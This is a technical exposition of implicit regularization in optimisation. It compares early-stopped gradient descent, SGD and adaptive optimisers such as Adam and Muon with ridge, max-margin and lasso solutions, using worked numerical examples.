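*The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had already compared one-pass descent with ridge by the number of samples each needs to reach the same risk. Its one-pass descent uses a constant step size and averages the coefficients over the second half of training. With Gaussian features, a bounded signal-to-noise ratio and variances that do not fall too quickly, one-pass descent needs at most a logarithmic factor more samples than ridge. But on some problems, ridge with the best λ needs about n²/log²(n) samples to match one-pass descent with n. Ignoring constants, ridge would then need about 21,000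 samples to match one-pass descent with 1,000.

A problem with two features shows why the conditions matter. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and no effect, and the other has a tiny variance and a large coefficient. Least squares handles this easily, but stochastic gradient descent gets almost no gradient from the second feature and needs many more samples. Zou and colleagues compared tuned one-pass descent with tuned ridge in simulations with 200 features. Descent needed at most about a constant factor more samples than ridge when all the true coefficients were equal, and far fewer when almost all the signal was in the highest-variance direction.

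### A problem that gradient descent can't solve well

Gradient descent can predict worse than one-pass descent, even though it can take any number of steps. Wu and colleagues construct an example with d ≥ n² features. The first feature has variance n^(−0.9) and a true coefficient of n^0.45, so it contributes a variance of 1 to the outcome. Each of the others has variance 1/d and no effect. For any stopping time and any stable step size, the excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2), even without noise. One-pass descent reaches an excess risk of order log(n)/n.

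The irrelevant features cause this. Their variances add up to about 1, so they add about 1/n to the effective ridge penalty λ̃, and no choice of λ ≥ 0 or t can remove this amount. The unfitted share of the first coefficient is therefore (1/n)/(n^(−0.9) + 1/n), or roughly n^(−0.1), and squaring this gives n^(−0.2).

With so many features, every training sample has a nearly unique pattern of values on the irrelevant ones. Gradient descent reuses the same samples at every step and gradually fits their outcomes through these patterns, until no error is left to move the first coefficient. One-pass descent uses each sample only once, so the patterns of earlier samples do not help to predict the next one, and the first coefficient keeps moving towards its true value.

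The rates apply to very large samples. With n = 10,000, fully trained gradient descent leaves about 28% of the first coefficient unlearned. One-pass descent with the theorem's step size, which starts near 1/4 and shrinks during training, would leave about 87%. With a constant step size of 1, it would leave about 8% on average.

Wu and colleagues also give a condition that rules out the counterexample. For every cut-off, the sum of the variances below it, divided by the cut-off, must be at most a fixed constant times the number of variances above it. Gradient descent is then never worse than one-pass descent by more than a constant factor. Variances that fall exactly as i^(−a) with a > 1 meet this condition, as do variances that fall exponentially.

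Practical training usually makes several passes over the data. Wu, in *A Statistical View Implicit Regularization*, notes that using each sample once per pass can do at least as well as both one-pass descent and gradient flow, because stopping after the first pass gives one-pass descent and taking tiny steps gives gradient flow. Drawing samples at random with replacement loses this benefit and does no better than gradient descent.

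### Benign overfitting and negative penalties

The counterexample comes from the theory of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training outcomes exactly and still predicts well. Many low-variance features make this possible, because the model can fit each training sample's noise using that sample's own pattern across them, which hardly ever recurs in new samples. The same features supply the built-in penalty, which improves prediction if the best amount of shrinkage is about that large and worsens it if the best amount is smaller.

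If the built-in penalty is too large, the best λ is negative. In the counterexample with n = 10,000 and d = 10⁸, setting λ to −0.9/n would cancel most of the built-in 1/n and reduce the unlearned share of the first coefficient from 28% to about 4%. It would also add noise to the irrelevant coefficients, but this would have little effect on predictions because their features vary so little.

The result that gradient descent is never much worse than ridge covers only λ ≥ 0 and step sizes up to the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of X'X/n. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for negative λ if step sizes can be up to twice that limit. This is plausible because Sonthalia and colleagues found that steps that overshoot can act as negative penalties.

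*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* studies a case in which we can calculate the built-in penalty exactly. A fraction ε of the training labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. A kernel method fits them by gradient flow on the squared error. In high dimensions, the kernel splits into a linear part, which can learn the rule, and a remainder, which can only memorise individual samples. Let b be the weight of the remainder divided by the weight of the linear part. When the method is trained until it fits every label, it multiplies the rule's component along each eigenvector by s/(s + b), where s is the eigenvalue. This is exactly ridge's factor with λ = b.

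The best value of b is π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, or 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random. If b is smaller, early stopping predicts better than fitting every label, but a ridge penalty λ that makes up the difference is strictly better than any stopping time. If b is equal to the best value or larger, neither early stopping nor a positive penalty helps. If it is larger, only a negative λ would bring the total back to the best value.

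Ridge's advantage here is consistent with the result of Wu and colleagues, which holds only up to a constant factor. The rule's direction is also random, and this isotropic case favours ridge. The gains at stake are small too. For one kernel, stopping at the best time helped by a few tenths of a percentage point.

The same paper reports an experiment on 7,000 photographs, of which 1,400 had random labels. Small and shallow networks predicted worse once they started to fit the random labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks predicted best after fitting all the random labels. The kernel calculation shows that this can happen but does not explain how the networks come to behave this way.

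### Choosing the stopping time

The risk comparisons guarantee that a good stopping time exists, but someone still has to find it. For ridge, a popular shortcut is generalised cross-validation. It estimates the error on new data from a single fit, as

average squared training error / (1 − df/n)²,

where df is the degrees of freedom. Gradient descent on least squares also has well-defined degrees of freedom, the sum of its shrinkage factors, so one would expect the formula to carry over.

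Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that generalised cross-validation (GCV) can fail to estimate the prediction risk of early-stopped gradient descent. They consider gradient descent with tiny steps as the numbers of samples and features grow in proportion. Even with a correct linear model and independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the GCV estimate fails to converge to the true risk at almost every stopping time, though it does converge for ridge. In a simulation with 3,000 samples and 6,000 features, the estimate for gradient descent was far from the true risk.

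Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 in both of two samples, and the outcomes are 3 and 1. Ridge with a penalty of 2w² added to the summed squared error gives w = 4/(2 + 2) = 1. The smoothing weight, which is how much a fitted value changes per unit change in its own outcome, is 0.25. The leave-one-out shortcut divides the first sample's error of 2 by 1 − 0.25, which gives 2.67. Refitting without the first sample gives w = 1/3 and the same error of 2.67, so the shortcut is exact here.

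One gradient step, w = 0.25 × (3 + 1), also gives w = 1 and a smoothing weight of 0.25, so the shortcut again predicts an error of 2.67. But the same step without the first sample gives w = 0.25 and an error of 2.75 on that sample.

For ridge, leaving out a sample gives the same fit as keeping it and replacing its outcome with the prediction of the model fitted without it, because the replaced sample has no error at that solution. In gradient descent the prediction changes from step to step, so a replacement that matches the final prediction has an error earlier in training and changes the coefficients.

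With more features than samples, the gap between the estimate and the true risk grows without limit as training continues. Both the training error and 1 − df/n go to zero, so the estimate depends on the ratio of the average squared unfitted share to the square of the average share. For ridge with a small λ, the unfitted shares are about λ/s, so λ cancels from this ratio. For gradient descent they are exp(−ηts), and an ever smaller fraction of directions accounts for nearly all of the unfitted part. The ratio therefore keeps growing, and the estimate diverges although the true risk does not.

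True leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model without each sample in turn, works for both methods. Patil and colleagues show that its error estimate converges to the true risk along the whole training path, even if the outcomes do not follow a linear model. The stopping time it selects has asymptotically the lowest risk on the path. However, it takes n training runs. Patil and colleagues derive an exact shortcut for gradient descent too, but it needs a full spectral decomposition of X, which takes more computation than solving the least-squares problem.

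### Combining a penalty with early stopping

Running gradient descent on the ridge objective multiplies each least-squares component by

s/(s + λ) × (1 − (1 − η(s + λ))^t),

which is ridge's factor times a factor that rises to 1 as training continues. The two kinds of shrinkage compound, so stopping early should help only if the penalty is too weak on its own.

In the three-coefficient example with noise variance 1, the best common factor is 0.77, which ridge reaches at λ = 0.3 with an expected total squared error of 2.31. With λ = 0.1, training to convergence gives a factor of 0.91 and an error of 2.56, but stopping after 16 steps of size 0.1 gives an error of 2.31. With λ = 1, the factor can't exceed 0.5, so stopping early always increases the error, for example from 3.26 at convergence to 3.68 after ten steps.

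Stark and Steinberger show that, under an isotropic prior, the error falls at every step for any λ at or above the best ridge penalty. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* finds the same threshold in its model, where early stopping helps exactly when λ is below the best ridge penalty.

The practical gain is one fewer setting to tune, because with a good λ one can train for as long as computing resources allow. Stark and Steinberger estimate the best λ directly from the data, with about as much computation as a single ridge fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation for ridge needs about that much computation for every candidate λ, even with its shortcut.

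This advice suits signals that spread over many directions. When the signal is concentrated in a few strong directions, adding a penalty brings saturation back, because the combined method always leaves at least a fraction λ/(s + λ) unfitted. In the example with a = 2 and r = 2, λ must be at most of order n^(−4/9) to keep the rate of n^(−8/9). Ignoring constants, that is 0.017 for 10,000 samples, below the best value of 0.025 for ridge alone.

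## What changes with a classification loss or another optimiser?

The results so far are for squared error and gradient descent. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss instead, and large models usually train with optimisers such as Adam. On a separable training set the logistic loss has no finite minimum, so without a penalty the coefficients keep growing as training continues. The optimiser determines the direction in which they grow, and only gradient descent and its close relatives tend towards the direction that a ridge penalty favours.

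### Logistic loss on separable data

Suppose each outcome y is a label, +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and predicts the score's sign. The logistic loss of a sample is log(1 + exp(−y × score)), and the model's probability for the label +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). A training set is linearly separable if some coefficients give every sample a score with the same sign as its label. Linearly independent samples are always separable, and samples are typically linearly independent when d is at least n.

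If a set of coefficients classifies every training example correctly, doubling them doubles every score and lowers the logistic loss on every example. The training loss can therefore always fall further, and under gradient descent the coefficients grow in size without bound. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared coefficients, the solution is finite for every λ > 0, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the loss falls.

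The exponential loss, exp(−y × score), is almost the same as the logistic loss once the score is large, and it gives a simple formula for the weights when there is only one training sample. If that sample has feature values (2, 1) and label +1, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (2, 1) × log(1 + 5ηt)/5 after t tiny steps of size η.

| ηt | Training loss | Gradient descent | Penalty with λ = 1/(ηt) |
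|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 2.49, 1.24 | 1.87, 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 4.33, 2.16 | 3.46, 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 6.17, 3.08 | 5.15, 2.57 |

Each hundredfold increase in ηt adds only about 1.84 and 0.92 to the two coefficients.

### The maximum-margin direction

The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y × score over the training samples, divided by the size of the coefficients. The ℓ2 margin measures size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, although the coefficients have no limit under gradient descent on the logistic loss, their direction converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin. After t steps the coefficients are ŵ log t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ has the smallest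 sum of squares among all coefficients for which y × score is at least 1 on every sample. In the example, ŵ is (0.4, 0.2).

The gradient is a sum of the training samples, each weighted by roughly exp(−y × score). As the coefficients grow, the samples with the smallest y × score receive nearly all the weight. The coefficients therefore end up pointing along a combination of the samples closest to the decision boundary, which characterises the maximum-margin classifier.

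An earlier result that Soudry and colleagues cite shows that ridge (ℓ2-penalised) solutions also tend to the maximum ℓ2-margin direction as λ goes to zero. At any fixed λ, the ridge solution generally does not have the maximum margin.

Unlike in least squares, the starting point does not affect the limiting direction of the coefficients. Starting from (1, −2) changed the least-squares solution from (2, 1) to (3, −1). Here gradient descent also keeps the (1, −2), but adds an ever larger multiple of (2, 1) to it. The ratio of the coefficients therefore approaches 2, though extremely slowly. It is still 6.6 at ηt = 1,000,000, where the coefficients are 7.17 and 1.08, and does not fall to 2.5 until ηt is about 2 × 10²⁵. In general, the direction approaches its limit at a rate of about 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

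Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on a standard set of small photographs, without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Growing coefficients make the model more confident, so each remaining mistake adds more to the loss. They recommend using the validation error rather than the loss to decide when to stop.

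### Early stopping with noisy labels

If labels are noisy, training for longer can substantially increase the loss on new samples. Suppose a new sample has the label +1 with probability 0.9. Its expected logistic loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the score is log 9 = 2.2. The loss rises to 0.51 at a score of 5, 1.0 at 10 and 2.0 at 20, as the model's predicted probability approaches 1 instead of 0.9.

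Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They assume Gaussian features, labels that follow a logistic model, and at least as many features as samples. With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess logistic risk of gradient descent goes to zero as the sample size n grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If gradient descent instead runs to convergence, the logistic risk is infinite for every n, and the error in the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant.

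Infinite risk could just reflect the infinite coefficients, so Wu and colleagues also study the classification error, which depends only on the coefficients' direction. They consider problems in which the outcome depends on a few directions and the number of features is of order n log n. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess classification error of at least order 1/√(log n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.38 for 1,000 samples and still 0.27 for a million. These classifiers therefore need a number of samples exponential in 1/ε² to reach a small excess error ε, whereas early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many.

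This lower bound covers a particular class of problems, and other researchers have found high-dimensional settings in which the maximum-margin classifier predicts well despite noise. The stopping time in the upper bounds depends on the true coefficients, so in practice it has to be chosen using validation data. The comparison is between early stopping and unregularised training, not ridge, and Wu and colleagues note that their upper bounds carry over easily to ℓ2-penalised logistic regression.

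### How far apart the two paths can be

Logistic regression has no shrinkage factors to compare, because the curvature of the loss changes as the coefficients grow. Wu and colleagues instead compare gradient descent directly with the ℓ2-penalised solution, for any loss L that is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Let w be the coefficients after t steps from zero, with a step size no larger than the inverse of that bound. Let u be the penalised solution with λ = 1/(ηt). Two inequalities hold, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm:

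L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖²

L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first is a standard property of gradient descent. The second holds because u minimises the penalised loss, which rises at least quadratically away from its minimum. Adding the two and cancelling gives ‖w − u‖² ≤ ‖w‖²/2, so ‖w‖ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times ‖u‖, and the angle between w and u is at most 45 degrees.

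This result is very general but loose. In the one-sample example, the two directions are identical and the ratio of the norms falls from 1.33 to 1.20. In least squares with small steps, the same calibration keeps the ratio for each component between 1 and 1.30. An angle of 45 degrees would matter a lot for a classifier, because two linear classifiers that far apart disagree on a quarter of new samples if the features are uncorrelated Gaussians with equal variances.

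The bound also does not apply directly to prediction error. In their later paper, Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent's excess risk is at most a constant times ridge's, but their theorem is for linear regression and relies on its explicit formulas. The logistic risk bounds above are upper bounds that may not be tight, so they cannot show whether early stopping or a penalty has lower risk.

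On separable data, the angle between the gradient descent and ridge paths goes to zero, but the distance between them may not. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance goes to zero, with a suitable λ for each t, if the samples closest to the decision boundary span the same space as all the samples. They also give an example with two samples, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. In this example the distance grows without bound, at a rate of at least order log log ‖w‖, whatever λ is chosen for each t. They conjecture that the distance always goes either to zero or to infinity.

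### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small ℓ2 norm because it steps along the negative gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given ℓ2 step length. Steepest descent applies the same rule with other norms. With the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the best step changes only the coefficient with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent. With the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value), the best step changes every coefficient by the same amount, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, which is sign descent.

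*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that steepest descent in any norm converges to the maximum margin for that norm. This holds for the exponential loss on separable data, from any starting point and with any small enough step size. Boosting, which adds one simple model at a time, favours a large ℓ1 margin because it is a form of coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm.

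The sample (2, 1) with label +1 is enough to distinguish the three norms. We can compare them by scaling the coefficients so that the sample's score is 5.

| Method | Favoured norm | Coefficients | Score of (−1, 1.5) | Score of (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | 2, 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | 2.5, 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | 1.67, 1.67 | 0.83 | 3.33 |

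All three classify the training sample correctly, but no two agree on both new samples. Coordinate descent behaves like the lasso and drops the weaker feature. Sign descent gives both features equal weight, which neither ridge nor the lasso does here. Which classifier is best depends on how the true labels relate to the features. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that knowing an optimiser's implicit bias is not enough to conclude that it generalises better.

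The theorem does not carry over to squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on a regression problem with two samples and three features. The exact fit reached depended on the step size, and even with tiny steps it was not the fit with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. In classification on separable data, the early steps become negligible as the coefficients grow, but in regression training stops at a finite point and the early steps still affect the fit. Even in classification, AdaGrad, which divides each coefficient's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, can end in a direction that depends on the starting point and the step size.

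### Mirror descent

Mirror descent applies the gradient step to the slope of a convex function ψ, the potential, at w instead of to w itself. Gradient descent is the case where ψ is half the sum of the squared weights. With squared error, if the slope starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the training samples, by the same argument as for gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues show that if mirror descent then reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest ψ of all exact fits, whatever the step size.

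One useful potential for mirror descent is the hyperbolic entropy, whose slope in each coefficient is arcsinh(w/β) for a chosen scale β. Suppose the sample (2, 1) has outcome 5, as in the regression example. Mirror descent ends at (2.09, 0.81) for β = 1 and at (2.44, 0.11) for β = 0.01. Gradient descent ends at (2, 1), and the lasso tends to (2.5, 0) as its penalty vanishes, so reducing β moves the solution away from the gradient descent solution and towards the lasso limit.

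In *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020), Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini simulated 200 samples with 100 features, of which only ten had an effect, and noise of standard deviation 5. With each method stopped at its best time, mirror descent with the hyperbolic entropy had an excess risk nearly ten times lower than gradient descent's. The lasso similarly beat ridge on the same problem.

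Their theory explains why stopping helps. Choose any reference coefficients, such as the best linear predictor, and measure the distance to them in a way that corresponds to ψ. With tiny steps, this distance falls at a rate equal to

training error of the current fit − training error of the reference + average squared difference between their predictions,

where both errors are averages over the samples. The distance therefore keeps falling until the current fit beats the reference on the training data by as much as their predictions differ. Stopping there gives a fit that is at least as good as the reference in training and no further from it than the starting point was. The size of the set of such fits, measured by how well they can follow random noise, limits the excess risk. The argument works for any potential and does not need the outcomes to follow a linear model, although it does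 need them to be bounded.

*Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini, 2025) compares early-stopped mirror descent with least squares restricted to a convex set of coefficients, such as those whose absolute values sum to at most some cap. It gives conditions on the potential under which some of the sharpest known risk bounds for restricted least squares also hold for mirror descent. Its bound for the ℓ1 cap, which corresponds to the lasso, is the tightest known. Like the bounds of Vaškevičius and colleagues, these apply to prediction error and don't prove that the coefficients match.

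### Adam

Adam divides a running average of each coefficient's gradient by the root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant ε, often 10⁻⁸. While the gradients are much larger than ε, every coefficient moves by about the same amount per step, as in sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam without ε tends to the maximum ℓ∞ margin, for step sizes that shrink during training. With a positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent with step size η/ε. The final direction therefore has the maximum ℓ2 margin instead.

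This switch takes very long to affect the classifier. If Adam takes pure sign steps on the earlier sample (2, 1), with exponential loss and ε = 10⁻⁸, until the loss reaches ε, both coefficients grow to about 6.1, and the step sizes add up to the same amount. Adam then adds multiples of (2, 1) to the coefficients. To raise their ratio from 1 to 1.5, halfway to the ℓ2 solution's ratio of 2, the later step sizes must add up to about 4 × 10¹².

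Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, prove this for general separable data. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps. Reaching a fixed ℓ2 margin higher than that of any classifier with the maximum ℓ∞ margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. In simulations with 64 samples and 128 features, they measured Adam just after the switch for ε = 10⁻¹¹. Its updates differed from scaled gradients by only 6%, but 83% of the gap in ℓ2 margin remained. For realistic training times, the ℓ∞ result therefore describes Adam better in this setting, even though the ℓ2 result holds in the limit.

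All of this assumes that Adam uses the whole training set at each step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) set ε to zero and use one sample at a time in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*. Adam's denominator then adds up the squared gradients of individual samples instead of squaring their average. If every sample has features of equal absolute value, such as (2, 2, −2), the denominator is the same for every coefficient, so Adam only rescales the gradient and converges to the maximum ℓ2-margin direction. On other data, the final direction depends on the data and may be neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ maximum-margin direction. Sign descent with enough momentum still maximises the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size, and stochastic gradient descent still maximises the ℓ2 margin.

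### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices that developers use to train large language models. It replaces each gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but singular values all close to 1, much as sign descent makes all the entries of a step equal in size. The matching norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Earlier work showed that an idealised Muon, with singular values of exactly 1, tends to the maximum spectral margin on separable data.

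Computing exact singular values takes a lot of compute, so practical versions divide the gradient by its ℓ2 norm plus a constant ε and then apply a polynomial a fixed number of times, usually five. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version tends to the maximum Frobenius margin, which is the ℓ2 margin of all the matrix entries together. As with Adam, this happens because the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. The polynomial then acts almost linearly, so each step is close to a gradient step.

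They test a single sample, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Maximising the Frobenius margin requires diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and maximising the spectral margin requires equal weights, just as for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins with the sample (2, 1). With a positive ε, the ratio approached 2 during 500,000 updates, and did so sooner for a larger ε. With ε = 0 and the usual five applications of the polynomial, the ratio is between 5/9 and 3/4, so the entry with the smaller feature value gets the larger weight and neither margin is maximised. With a simpler cubic polynomial, training maximises the spectral margin if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the training time.

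These theorems are for linear classifiers. Gronich and Vardi's *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idealised results to smooth neural networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights. With shrinking step sizes, Adam without ε favours the ℓ∞ margin and Muon favours a margin based on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case, because training tends to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but need not have the largest margin.

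## When does gradient descent behave like the lasso?

Gradient descent on a linear model can behave like the lasso if each coefficient is a product of two numbers and gradient descent trains those two numbers. Large coefficients then grow much faster than small ones. If all the coefficients start close to zero, their averages over the training run follow the lasso, exactly for some data sets and approximately for others. Plain gradient descent, which trains the coefficients directly, does not behave like the lasso.

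### Coefficients written as products

A diagonal linear network is a linear model with coefficients w = u∘v, so each coefficient is the product of the matching entries of u and v. It is a two-layer neural network in which every feature has its own unit and the units only multiply. It can represent exactly the same predictors as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in the result comes from training.

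Take one coefficient w = uv, and let g be the rate at which half the average squared training error falls as w rises. With tiny steps, plain gradient descent changes w at rate g. Gradient descent on the two factors changes u at rate vg and v at rate ug, so their product changes at rate

(u² + v²) × g.

The multiplier u² + v² is at least 2|w|, and close to 2|w| when u and v are similar in size. A coefficient therefore grows at a rate roughly proportional to its current size.

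The algebra is simplest when u and v are the same vector, so that w = u∘u. The coefficients then can't be negative, and each one changes at the rate w′ = 4wg.

### The three-coefficient example

With orthonormal features, g is b − w, where b is the least-squares coefficient. A positive coefficient that starts at a small value ε then follows

w′ = 4w(b − w).

Let t be training time, the number of steps times the step size. While w is far below b, it is about ε × exp(4bt), so it grows exponentially, and faster when b is larger. It then levels off at b. The rise from near zero to near b happens around t = log(1/ε)/(4b). With ε = 10⁻⁵, this formula gives times of 0.96, 2.9 and 14.4 for least-squares coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.2. The exact times at which w reaches half of b are 1.05, 2.9 and 12.4.

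A smaller start delays every switch, so it helps to measure time as

μ = 4t/log(1/ε).

A coefficient then switches on near μ = 1/b, whatever its starting value. As ε goes to zero, the switch becomes a jump, so at time μ every coefficient whose least-squares value is above 1/μ has reached that value and the rest are zero. This is hard thresholding, which is also what best subset selection does when the features are orthonormal.

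Averaging the weights over time gives the lasso solution. By time μ, a coefficient that has switched on has been zero for a time 1/b and equal to b for the remaining μ − 1/b, so its average is b(μ − 1/b)/μ = b − 1/μ. A coefficient that has not switched on averages zero. The average is therefore the larger of b − 1/μ and zero, which is the lasso solution with τ = 1/μ.

At μ = 2, the matching lasso penalty is τ = 0.5, as in the first section.

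| Start ε | Weights at μ = 2 | Average of the weights up to μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.00, 0.99, 0.05 | 2.38, 0.50, 0.03 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.00, 1.00, 0.001 | 2.45, 0.50, 0.0002 |
| Limit as ε → 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Lasso, τ = 0.5 | | 2.5, 0.5, 0 |

The average approaches the lasso solution slowly as the starting value ε shrinks, because the error in the largest coefficient falls only as 1/log(1/ε). Moving that coefficient from 2.45 to 2.495 would require a starting value of about 10⁻⁴⁸. People usually keep the last weights of a training run rather than the average. Here those weights would be 3, 1 and 0, which are sparse like the lasso solution but have no shrinkage to offset the search for features.

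### Features switch on in steps

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) derive the whole training path for correlated features in the limit where the initial weights approach zero. The weights jump from one plateau to the next until they reach the least-squares solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Each plateau is a least-squares fit that uses only some of the features. It is also a saddle point of the loss in u and v, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

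Each feature has a running total, the integral of g over the rescaled time μ. (For w = u∘v, μ is 2t/log(1/ε), because growth is half as fast as for w = u∘u.) A feature's coefficient is zero while its total is strictly between −1 and 1. When a total reaches 1 or −1, the weights jump to the best fit in which coefficients are non-negative for features with a total of 1, non-positive for features with a total of −1, and zero for all others. With orthonormal features, the total is bμ until the feature switches on, so it reaches 1 at μ = 1/b, as before.

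Pesme and Flammarion show that if the features are nearly orthonormal and the true coefficients are few and clearly different in size, the features switch on one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. With correlated features, some can also switch off. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ have variance 1, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, x₃ has correlation 0.6 with each of them, and the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂. x₃ isn't needed, but it switches on first because its covariance with the outcome is 1.2, compared with 1 for x₁ and x₂. Its weight jumps to 1.2 at μ = 0.83. At μ = 1.43 its weight drops to 0 and the weights of x₁ and x₂ jump to 1.

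Pesme and Flammarion's result needs almost no assumptions about the data, but it gives no rate at which the path approaches its limit. In their experiments, the approximation got worse quickly after each jump.

### The averaged path and the lasso

The link between the average and the lasso does not depend on orthonormal features. Under the rule w′ = 4wg, the logarithm of each coefficient grows at rate 4g. With squared error, g is a linear function of the weights, so the average of g over training equals g evaluated at the averaged weights. For every feature, therefore,

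g at the averaged weights = log(w(t)/ε)/(4t).

As ε goes to zero, the right-hand side tends to 1/μ for every feature that is switched on at time t, and is at most 1/μ for the others. The lasso solution with non-negative coefficients satisfies almost the same conditions, with g equal to τ for every feature with a non-zero coefficient and at most τ for the rest. The two sets of conditions can differ only if a feature switched on earlier and has since switched off, because its average is still positive but its g may have dropped below 1/μ.

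Berthier (2026) proves this in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, assuming that μ times each lasso coefficient, at penalty τ = 1/μ, only increases or only decreases as μ grows. Under this condition, the lasso objective at the averaged weights tends to its minimum as ε goes to zero, for every μ. The theorem concerns the objective rather than the coefficients because the lasso can have several solutions. One training run then yields the whole lasso path, with earlier stopping corresponding to a larger penalty.

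The condition is weaker than requiring the lasso coefficients to move in one direction. In the three-feature example, the lasso coefficient of the unneeded feature rises to 0.5 at τ = 0.7, then falls to zero as τ shrinks. While it falls, μ times the coefficient stays at 0.71, so the condition holds. At τ = 0.2, the lasso coefficients are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.14, the same as the averaged weights at μ = 5.

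Pesme and Flammarion give a two-feature example in which the condition fails. The features have variances 1 and 0.1 and covariance 0.2, and the least-squares coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The weights jump at μ = 5, 6.7 and 23.3. The first coefficient is positive after the first jump, zero after the second and negative after the third.

| μ | Weights | Averaged weights | Lasso, τ = 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
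| 6 | 0.2, 0 | 0.033, 0 | 0.033, 0 |
| 10 | 0, 1.6 | 0.033, 0.533 | 0, 0.6 |
| 30 | −0.2, 2 | −0.033, 1.333 | −0.033, 1.333 |

At μ = 10 the averaged weights still include the first feature, which the lasso has already dropped. But the lasso objective at the averaged weights is only 0.8% above its minimum, and the averaged weights and the lasso agree again once the first feature returns with the opposite sign.

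When the condition fails, Berthier bounds the gap in the objective by a quantity that measures how far the lasso path reverses. The bound jumps after a reversal and then decays. He also simulated 1,000 random problems with three samples and four features, all drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ε = 10⁻⁵. The condition held in 76% of them. He plotted the gap for two problems that met the condition and two that did not. It stayed below 4% of the minimum in all four, and was about ten times smaller in the two that met the condition. These problems are tiny, and the condition probably fails more often with many correlated features, because every coefficient has to satisfy it. Earlier researchers had noticed that training paths resemble the lasso path but differ visibly from it. Berthier attributes the difference to their looking at the weights instead of their average.

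An explicit ridge penalty λ on u and v gives the lasso more directly. It amounts to a lasso penalty τ = λ on w, because the smallest possible value of (u² + v²)/2 for a given product w is |w|. Berthier shows that with both this penalty and early stopping, the averaged weights correspond to a lasso with τ = λ + 1/μ.

### How small the start must be

The same network behaves like ridge if it starts with large weights. Suppose u starts at √ε and v at zero. With tiny steps, u² − v² stays equal to ε throughout training, so the multiplier u² + v² equals √(ε² + 4w²). If ε is much larger than the coefficients, the multiplier is almost constant, so every coefficient follows plain gradient descent sped up by a factor of ε, with the same ridge-like shrinkage. With ε = 100, early stopping leaves the three coefficients in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1. If ε is much smaller than the coefficients, the multiplier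 is about 2|w|.

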